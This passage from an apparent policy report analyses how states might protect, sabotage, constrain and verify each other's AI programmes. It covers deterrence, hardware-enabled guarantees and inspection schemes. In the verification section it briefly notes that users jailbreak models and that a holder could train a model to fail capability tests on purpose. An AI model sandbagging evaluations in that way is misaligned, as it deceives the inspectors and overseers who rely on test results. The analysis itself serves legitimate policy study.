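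However, some countermeasures would frighten a rival. A better defence against AI-guided missiles might also stop nuclear ones, and fear that its nuclear missiles could be stopped seems to have encouraged Russia to build Poseidon. Software patches, vaccine stocks and backup control systems for power grids are much less likely to alarm a rival.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents and misuse to cause regular losses for countries that use AI, and argues that a country which handles them well could overtake the one that reached advanced AI first. Suppose the winner gains 10 a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents, while a more careful country starts two years later and each year gains 10 and loses 3. The careful country has the larger total before the end of the winner's fifth year. Jackson is writing about failures of AI rather than attacks by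 a rival, but leaders who accepted the argument would have less reason to treat second place as a catastrophe.

### Does spare capacity avoid the deadline?

Mueller observes that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others. A spare transformer, for example, can't be used to attack anyone. But a rival that sees spare capacity coming can still face a deadline to act before it is in place.

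In the earlier example, a strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a programme that runs at one exposed site. If the holder spreads the work over several such sites, and a rival has to knock out all of them with an independent chance at each, two sites lower the chance of success to 64 per cent. Seven lower it to 21 per cent, about the same as burying the single site. If the holder builds all six extra sites before the rival learns what the programme is for, the rival faces nearly the same deadline as before, and attacks at once if it puts the chance of danger above 0.375. If only one extra site is ready by then, the rival attacks at once only above about 0.65. If all seven sites existed from the beginning, the rival has no good moment to attack.

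Spreading out data centres early or slowly avoids the deadline. The United States is well placed to do this because its companies already run many data centres for commercial reasons. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the industry make it hard to attack effectively. A state that starts with one giant government project and then rushes to duplicate it gets little of this benefit.

Spare chips, unlike concrete, can also be used to train a larger model, and a rival can't know that they will stay idle. A rival that thinks six extra sites would raise the possible harm from 100 to 150 attacks before they are finished if it puts the chance of danger above about 0.25. A holder that wants resilience without alarming rivals should start with things that help it recover but don't speed up its research, such as replacement power equipment and repair crews. Backup copies of the weights also help,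 but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

The calculation also assumes that the sites fail separately. Seven data centres that depend on the same grid, the same software or the same factory in Taiwan may share a weak point, and a rival will look for it. Mueller recommends that the government pay people to search for such weaknesses as an attacker would, because the most important ones may not be obvious. Companies may resist paying to fix them, and Washington has limited influence over companies that don't see the need. It can do more to improve attribution, the ability to identify an attacker, which Mueller considers desirable under any strategy.

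### The quarrel over "Superpowers and AGI"

Most of this debate assumed that China would be the saboteur. In August 2026 *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper from the American think tank CNAS, considered the United States in that role, and the argument reached the general press. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official under President Obama. He assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is near or already exists, and asks what Washington and Beijing would do in four phases: when both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

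In his report, Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

The controversy is about what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes discusses diplomacy, stealing the technology, sabotage, and finally missiles and bombs. In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls physical strikes the most dangerous option. The options include strikes before China has finished its AGI, and he says officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

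The nine recommendations in the executive summary do not include bombing, although TechRadar's headline implies that they do. Under three of them, the government would run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI, and set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. Stokes does think officials should study preventive war seriously, which is enough to alarm China.

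Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's closeness to official Washington, noting that Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat. The Chinese news site Guancha reported the reaction in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a headline that begins with a phrase meaning roughly "utterly reckless". Guancha objected that a technology that doesn't yet exist had become a reason to attack civilian facilities.

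Some Americans were about as critical. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and he thought it reckless to bomb data centres over what someone might do with them later. TechRadar asked how Washington would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally entitled to bomb American data centres to protect itself. By the logic of MAIM, China would be, because Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence, whichever state is ahead.

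They also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. The Chinese commentary shows no sign of that yet, though newspapers may not reflect what military planners think. Publishing such options may do some harm. A Chinese official who reads that Americans are studying strikes has a new reason to bury data centres, and an American official who believes hardening reveals hostile intent will then have a new reason to strike. Delaney recommends that those who prefer MAIM make contingency plans for sabotage, so that leaders have better options in a sudden crisis, but that benefit has to be weighed against this harm. The timing was also unhelpful, because Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

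### Choosing a posture

All three options work badly for the desert complex. If the government leaves it exposed, a rival can sabotage it. Burying it gives the rival a deadline for attacking, and building copies of it looks like an even larger bid for dominance. These problems arise because the government has put a programme aimed at monopoly in one place. It would do better to spread the work out from the start and drop the aim of monopoly.

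A large nuclear power with a varied commercial industry seems best served by relying mainly on resilience and good attribution, while reserving retaliation for large attacks and strict security for the weights of the most dangerous models. Deliberate exposure makes more sense as a bargain between two states of similar strength, covering a few very large projects that both can inspect. A state that adopted it alone would risk sabotage without gaining any leverage over its rival. Weaker states have fewer choices because they can't easily threaten to retaliate or afford many sites.

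| Posture | What it prevents | What it provokes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Strikes and sabotage, once finished | An attack during construction | The rival isn't yet afraid, or any strike would cost it too much |
| Threat of retaliation | Large attacks with a known culprit | Small, deniable attacks | The holder's forces can survive a strike and it can identify attackers |
| Deliberate exposure (MAIM) | Bids for monopoly, and a rival's fear of losing any means to stop one | Frequent sabotage, theft by third parties, hidden projects | Two similar powers can see each other's projects and agree on what is intolerable |
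| Resilience and countermeasures (AGI Rideout) | Gains from striking the holder, and the holder's own urge to strike | Suspicion of spare chips and of defences that might stop nuclear missiles | The industry is already spread out and defences can keep pace with AI |
| Restraint, assurance and resilience (Mazarr) | Fear of a surprise attack on either programme | Doubts about the promises, especially if both sides hide their sites | Progress is gradual and uneven |
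| Strikes on the rival's programme | A rival's breakthrough, perhaps only for a few years | Retaliation, a wider war, a buried replacement | Hardly ever against a nuclear-armed state |

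## Decide what the protected state can credibly promise

Several of these postures depend on promises. Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and even a state that relies on hardened facilities would like its rival to believe that it won't use its lead to dominate. Protection makes such promises harder to believe because it removes one way the rival could punish a breach.

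Suppose the holder has promised not to use its AI to coerce the rival, and would gain 50 by breaking the promise. The rival would respond by striking the holder's AI programme, which is worth 100 to the holder. If the strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the programme, the holder expects to lose 80 and does better to keep the promise. Once hardening has cut that chance to 20 per cent, the holder expects to lose only 20 and does better to break it. The holder may still intend to keep the promise, but the rival now has to trust it to do so.

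A rival with nuclear weapons can still punish an attempt to conquer it, but it can't plausibly threaten nuclear war over a broken promise to share a model or sell chips. Hardening therefore weakens smaller promises like these the most.

### Why good behaviour today proves little

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show *restraint*, meaning that it would not threaten the survival of its adversaries even if AI made that easy. They focus on the government rather than the companies building the AI, partly because foreign governments may see little difference between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, to American state power. Patell and Guest argue that restraint serves American interests, whether or not the United States owes its adversaries reassurance, because a war would be extremely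 damaging even if the United States were likely to win it.

A promise about AI has to hold after the state that made it has become much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. A rival can infer little about how the United States would behave once other countries can't hurt it from how it behaves while they still can. A penalty that looks severe now may also look trivial once AI has made the country facing it many times richer.

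The *type shift* problem is that a state's character may change after it makes a promise. Game theorists call a state's hidden character its "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit an overwhelming advantage. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's type never changes, but governments change. One American president concluded the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and the next one left it. Great power might also change the ambitions of leaders who were sincere when they made the promise.

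In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that fully trusts the present government still holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*,

where *p* is the chance that the government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, *c* is what a war now would cost the rival, and *V* is what the rival would lose if the holder dominated it. If *c* is 30 and *V* is 100, the rival tolerates a chance of up to 30 per cent. Suppose the advantage will take two more presidencies to arrive, and each new president has a 20 per cent chance of being aggressive. The chance that at least one of them will be is 36 per cent, so the rival attacks.

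### Paying to be believed

A government can make its words more convincing by attaching a cost to them. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek. A state *ties its hands* if it arranges to suffer a penalty for breaking its promise, as when a president would lose face by abandoning a public pledge. A *sunk cost* is one the state pays now and can never recover, such as the expense of mobilising troops. An *instalment cost* is one it will go on paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. A *reducible cost* works like a deposit, which the state pays now and gets back by keeping its promise.

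Sunk costs don't make a state's promise credible when the prize is dominance, even though an insincere state might seem unlikely to incur them. Suppose the rival will attack any state that doesn't incur them, and that the state would lose 50 in the war. An aggressive state would gain 100 from dominating the rival, while a restrained state would gain nothing.

| | Pays 40 and avoids the war | Refuses to pay and is attacked |
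|---|---|---|
| Restrained state | −40 | −50 |
| Aggressive state | 100 − 40 = 60 | −50 |

The restrained state and the aggressive state both pay, so the rival can't tell from the payment which one it faces. Raising the price doesn't help, because the restrained state will pay up to 50 and the aggressive one up to 150. The aggressive state will pay more because it gains more from keeping the peace until it is ready. Instalment costs also fail, because the aggressive state can pay them out of its winnings.

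A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise can make the promise credible. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive state does better by keeping its promise. The rival never learns which kind of state it faces, but no longer needs to. A deposit of 100 has the same effect. A promise can reveal a state's character only in the unusual case where an aggressive state fears being overtaken so much that it would rather fight now than bind itself.

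A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit. Other governments usually punish cheating by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think a ruined reputation would still hurt such a state, but probably not enough. Before the holder hardened its data centre, the rival could impose such a penalty by wrecking it. A holder that wants both protection and credibility has to put something else at risk.

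### Giving up the means to dominate

A holder could instead make the promise impossible, or nearly impossible, to break. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate other countries, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or it might build AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them to dominate other countries, no matter who gives the order.

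Nobody knows how to build either reliably. Users often get models to do things their developers trained them to refuse, and the holder, which has the weights, could easily reverse the training. General ability may also bring dangerous skills, which developers would have to find and suppress. An AI that refused to design weapons could still invent sensors or materials that people build into weapons. Preventing that would mean blocking much useful science.

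An obedient AI could also help to build a successor that has no such limits. The holder would need a guarantee that each generation would pass the limits on to the next, and Patell and Guest warn that such a guarantee would be risky even if it were possible. It would make the AI's goals harder to correct, and a government could use the same technique to lock in bad principles permanently.

The rival would also have to believe that no secret, unrestricted system exists. That is hard to show because it depends on searches for hidden computing capacity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect those searches to be the first check to fail as dangerous training needs less compute.

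### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures. Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, so a rival has reason to discount them. But regular talks let each new set of officials renew the promise, which helps with the type shift problem. The talks may also show the holder that its rival doubts the promise, while the holder still has time to do more.

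Developers publish *model specifications*, documents that set out how their AI should behave. These could require the AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government could adopt strict rules about who may use a version without that requirement, and appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.

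Congress could make secret or sudden attacks harder. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in special access programmes, and for some of these the defense secretary can restrict reports to a few members of Congress. Lawmakers could forbid such restrictions for weapons derived from AI. They could also require the president to consult them before a first strike, but the wording would need to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. Patell and Guest add that such reforms could backfire if foreign governments took them as a sign that new AI weapons were close.

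All these measures depend on American institutions to restrain American leaders, and recent events give rivals reason to doubt that restraint. The Trump administration held that it didn't need Congress's approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran. Five days after the date on Patell and Guest's paper, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A Chinese official who reads an American pledge to respect sovereignty will remember these events.

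### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider three much more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is escrow, in which a third party would hold something valuable and keep it if the United States broke its promise. If the deposit had a fixed return date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. They suggest using AI chips as the deposit, because the United States could house them permanently in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely. The host's power over data centres abroad, which Brookings treats as a danger, would in this case make the promise credible.

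The deposit would have to stay large compared with the gains from dominance, so the United States might have to add to it as its economy grew. An aggressive United States might also try to take its chips back by force. To prevent the host from destroying the chips first, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the holder's arsenal and the holder could not secretly modify or replace them. The holder might also try to fool them by faking an attack, and an enemy might try to fool them by hiding one. A weapon that won't work inside another country's borders is easier to design because it only has to detect its location.

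*Automatic degradation* would disable some of the holder's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres, if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. The 2015 agreement with Iran contained a diplomatic version. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A power cut would work whether or not other states recognised it, but a false alarm could disable the assets of a country that had done nothing wrong.

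Patell and Guest conclude that if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, reassurance is very difficult but might be achievable with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the case where the rival is unsure, which they consider more realistic.

Uncertainty about the advantage makes it easier for American promises to reassure the rival, as the earlier numbers illustrate. Suppose the rival tolerates a 30 per cent chance of domination and puts the chance that the United States would abuse the advantage at 70 per cent. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, American promises have to bring that estimate down to 30 per cent. If it instead thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States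 would get it if so, the promises have to lower the estimate only to about 61 per cent. They also have to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

Some researchers want to use AI chips to guarantee promises. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks its rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

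Either the owner or a group of states could set the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a system in which every chip accepts a new rule only if all of a few major states or blocs have signed it cryptographically. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid set stops working. To keep one state from threatening to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the existing rules. If a majority could also adopt new rules, a large state would worry that the others might combine to slow down its chips.

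Such a system would make it harder for a new government to abandon its predecessor's promise. The government could still have its factories make unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give other states a chance to react. The states would have to trust the device. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a guarantee processor and let the chip run only when the two processors' results matched.

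The worst failure would be one-sided. If one state secretly found a flaw that unlocked its own chips, its rivals would still be bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only checks compliance might be more stable than one that chips enforce, because everyone could abandon it as soon as someone cheated. In their model, a state keeps an agreement if

*W*(1 − *D*)*F* < 1,

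where keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an unrestricted race is worth *W*, *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *F* is the chance that the first state to cheat would win. If *W* is 1.5 and *D* is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as *F* is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, *F* has to stay below about 56 per cent, hardly better than an even race.

Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep *F* low. Hardening raises *F*, because a rival that discovers the cheating can do less to stop it. A state that joined such an agreement and then buried its data centres would make its own promise less believable.

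### Staying level or staying safe

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a state might make. Under a *balance-of-power guarantee*, no major state gets far ahead in AI. States could cap the compute used for training, share access to the best models, or give each bloc the power to switch off much of the others' AI hardware. They compare this last arrangement to a less explosive version of MAIM. Under a *sovereignty guarantee*, the leader can pull ahead as long as it doesn't threaten other states' independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest's restraint is a promise of the second, weaker kind.

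The leader will usually prefer to guarantee sovereignty, because that lets it keep most of the benefits of its lead. The follower has good reason to ask for more. A treaty can ban the threats people foresee, such as better missile defence, but the leader's AI may later discover others. By then the follower will have much less influence over the terms. Checking that nobody was working on an unforeseen weapon could also mean monitoring the leader's entire research system.

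Sharing access to a model comes closest to a promise the holder can't take back. With the proposed chips, the holder could encrypt its model so that it ran only on approved devices in the rival's territory. The rival could use the model in private but not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the holder could not withdraw it. The rival would receive part of the gains before the balance shifted, when it could still count on them. But it would have no claim on the next model, and it would get less out of the current one if it had few chips.

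### How long would the chips take?

Nobody can buy such a chip yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by readiness and judged that the guarantee processor and hardware off-switches still need research and development. He called joint cryptographic approval of training runs speculative because no prototype exists. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding, but says no projects were active when it was posted.

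The security problems are severe. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the main difficulties are likely to include building a processor that every side can verify and an enclosure that nobody can open undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that a flaw in the security features could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

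*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in guarantees would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones in leading AI development. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. AI may have taken over the work of large research teams well before then, if Anthropic's forecast is right. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their built-in software would be quicker but less secure, so the first agreements would probably have to rely on people and buildings.

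### The plan to share the atom

The United States proposed an agreement of that kind in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, how the world might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run every dangerous plant and stockpile, while countries and companies kept the safe uses.

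Lilienthal's board saw that other countries could not feel secure while all the plants were in the United States, because their safety depended on American good intentions or on secret bomb programmes of their own. The Authority would therefore spread its plants among several countries. It could not defend them against the host governments, and the board expected any UN guard to be "little more than a token". If a host seized the plants on its territory, other states would have similar ones on theirs.

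The board also wanted to keep stockpiles small and in forms unsuitable for bombs. A state that seized a plant would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Other states would see the seizure and have that time to respond.

The plan failed partly because the United States would have kept its bombs, plants and much of its knowledge until the later stages. The board pointed out that Americans would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed before it was complete. This made it easier to win support for the proposal in Washington, but harder for Moscow to accept it.

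President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made its terms harsher. He insisted on punishment for violators that no great power could veto in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union was usually outvoted. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and the talks had collapsed by 1948. Stalin might have refused any version, since his own bomb programme was well under way.

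### Could a host seize a joint AI project?

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could concentrate all leading AI development in one international project. Members would already know the project's methods, so they would have less need to steal them from one another. They would still have to make sure nobody was secretly running a rival project. Aarne and Petrie call the joint project a significant political demand, but think it could grow out of arrangements for sharing models or vetoing training runs.

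Other proposals would share control more narrowly. Ansari describes a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield that includes an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a partnership for advanced AI between the United States and its allies. An allied project might prevent quarrels among its members, but China would see it as a larger and better-protected holder of advanced AI.

A project that included both China and the United States would need the safeguards that Lilienthal's board wanted, and AI lacks one of them, a year's delay between seizure and use. Members could spread data centres among several countries, and everyone would notice if a host sent soldiers to seize one. But a seized model could run as soon as someone had the weights and enough chips. A host could also copy the weights secretly, without seizing the data centre.

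Locks on the chips could replace some of the missing delay. If the chips needed a new licence from several states every three months, a host that seized them just after a renewal could use them for three months. If AI had made research ten times as fast, the host could make 30 months of progress at the old pace in that time. Daily licences would cut the gain to about ten days, but any state whose signature was essential could then halt the project within a day.

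Dividing custody of the weights raises a similar conflict. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret key so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. If five states held shares of the key to the weights, two of them could not steal the model together or block the other three from using it. Requiring all five shares would make theft harder but would let any one state block the rest. Under either rule, the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and they do this inside some country's borders. The scheme therefore depends on enclosures that can resist a government with sole access to the building and plenty of time.

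Until such enclosures exist, partners are best protected against a host if they have comparable models and chips of their own, much as Lilienthal's board intended for atomic plants. A leading state would have to give up its lead to create that balance, and it would again want to do so last. The board thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in less than three and a half. America's lead over China now seems to be months rather than years, so Washington would be giving up less than Truman believed he was. Washington will probably find this harder to accept if AI starts to speed up its own development and the lead begins to look permanent.

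## Decide what monitoring and inspection can establish

If the United States ever gave up part of its AI lead, it would want to know that China wasn't secretly using the time to overtake it. China would want the same assurance about the United States. Verification is how one state checks another's claims about what it has and what it does or doesn't do. The table ranks the claims a rival might want to check about an AI programme, from easiest to hardest to verify.

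| Claim | Main methods | Readiness in 2026 | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre exists here | Satellite images, electricity records | In use | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| It holds this many chips | Inspectors, cameras, chip tracking, location checks | Inspectors could start now, but location checks need safer chips | Smuggled chips, or several small sites working together |
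| A training run stayed under a limit | Records of chip use, re-running some of the work, network monitoring | Needs months to years of development | Unrecorded chip time, or better algorithms |
| The model lacks a capability | Tests on a model both sides can identify | Demonstrated for commercial models | The model does worse in tests than it could |
| No secret project exists | Whistle-blowers, interviews, spying | Available now, but of unknown reliability | Staff who are loyal, frightened or few |

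### Finding the building and counting the chips

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Their cooling makes them recognisable, because a site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

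Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap the number of calculations in a training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The strictest caps are the easiest to break in secret, because a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest in three days but take about eight years to pass the highest. This assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in training, about 40 per cent of its peak.

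Inspectors can count chips with very little technology. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors visiting a data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The only obstacle is getting permission to enter. A chip could also report its own location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could have another computer answer in its place.

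Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret data centres, because production depends on so few companies, including ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Tracking works less well for chips already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but could match only 15 per cent of them to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

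### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The holder of the chips records every job they run. Inspectors choose some of those jobs and re-run parts of them in a data centre that both states trust, to check whether the results match. They then add up the chip time they could not confirm and work out whether it would be enough for a forbidden training run.

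How much chip use inspectors have to account for depends on the limit. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out such a run. With a limit of 10²⁷, they would need to account for only a little over a fifth.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another way to check the holder's records. Inspectors would record a short digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the site, along with the time. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but the holder could later have to show that its declared jobs match it. The method can't find data centres that inspectors don't know about.

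Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart find promising, each group of 128 chips would have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but they couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for training. This would require physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

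Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build monitoring devices that sit outside the chip in as little as several months. New features inside the chip would take years. An inspector can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around both the external devices and the on-chip features until researchers make substantial progress.

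Even perfect accounting would measure only computing power. As algorithms improve, a training run that respects the limit can produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a model can gain abilities without further training, by reasoning longer about each question.

### Testing what a model can't do

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20s but let it keep its SS-25s, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI offers no comparable physical measurement. Researchers can sometimes work out what parts of a neural network do, but not well enough to produce evidence that every expert would accept.

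Inspectors would have to rely on tests, and they would first need to know that they were testing the model the holder actually uses. Some recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, UK AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined in which each could inspect the code without seeing the others' data. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not trust it with state secrets because its designers were not trying to keep out a great power. For those, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard together.

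A model can also fail a test and still have the ability. The holder could train it to do badly on purpose, or train it on the questions if it knew them in advance, so inspectors would have to keep some tests secret. Even without cheating, repeated failure doesn't rule out the ability. Kimi K3 failed all 41 of its attempts in one of the government tests, but a model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would still fail 41 attempts in a row about one time in 20. Further training could also add the skill a week after the inspectors left.

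### Proving that nothing is hidden

The hardest claim to verify is that a state has no secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state hides its work, other states cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some meant to expose covert projects.

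Baker and colleagues consider people the most readily available source of evidence now. Whistle-blower schemes, interviews and spying need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, a project of 360 people would have about a 30 per cent chance of exposure that year, and a project of 50 about 5 per cent. Projects may well get smaller as AI takes over more of the research, leaving fewer people who could reveal them.

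These figures may be too hopeful for a police state, because a state that can punish a whistle-blower's family can keep a large secret for a long time. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

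### What two clean years are worth

Now suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the holder has a secret project, and that monitoring would find a real one with probability 0.3 a year. These numbers are invented. After two years, the monitors have found nothing. An innocent holder would always pass both years, while a guilty one would pass with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The rival's suspicion is now

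0.2 × 0.49 / (0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

Two years of monitoring with no violation detected have cut the estimated probability of a hidden violation from 20 per cent to 11. Bringing it below 1 per cent would take nine such years in total. These figures depend heavily on how good the monitoring is.

| Chance of finding a real project each year | Suspicion after 1 clean year | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
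| 5% | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| 30% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 9% | 4% | 0.3% |

Whether 11 per cent is low enough depends on how much the rival would lose by striking. With the 37.5 per cent threshold from the earlier example, the rival would not have attacked even at 20 per cent. If it had less to lose and the threshold were 15 per cent, two clean years would prevent an attack, provided the rival waited for them. If the threshold were 5 per cent, the rival would still want to attack, but it wouldn't know where the secret project was. It would have to attack the holder's known data centres, chip supply or government instead.

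An alarm would give the rival a target. Suppose the monitors also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when there is no project. If an alarm goes off after the two clean years, the rival's suspicion rises from 11 to 42 per cent. That is above 37.5 per cent, so the rival attacks, even though the alarm is more likely to be false than true. A quick inspection could prevent this. If an inspection that would find a real project 70 per cent of the time finds nothing, suspicion falls to 18 per cent. Monitoring without a right to inspect suspicious sites could therefore make an attack more likely.

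The holder may also start cheating later. If an innocent holder has a 5 per cent chance each year of starting a secret project, the rival's estimate of the chance that the holder is cheating never falls below about 12 per cent, however many years pass without evidence of cheating.

Monitoring also has to detect violations in time. Daley points out that monitors who find a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provide information but no warning. If monitors have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a project each year, a two-year project has about an even chance of finishing undetected, and a three-month project has a chance of more than 90 per cent.

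### Inspectors who see too much

Better inspections would lower suspicion faster, but they would also reveal more to the rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that it endangers the state. If no arrangement does both, the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Their evidence comes from the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

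Iraq is the most worrying case for a state thinking of letting inspectors in. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it also had good reason to fear them. During the 1990s American intelligence services used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed targets that included those forces.

Even a small disclosure by inspectors could undo the protection a holder gained by spending years burying its data centre. In the earlier example, a strike on the hardened site cost the rival 30 and saved it only 20. Suppose the inspectors' reports show where the power cables enter, and a strike's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.35. A strike would then save 35, so a rival that learned the threat was real would attack.

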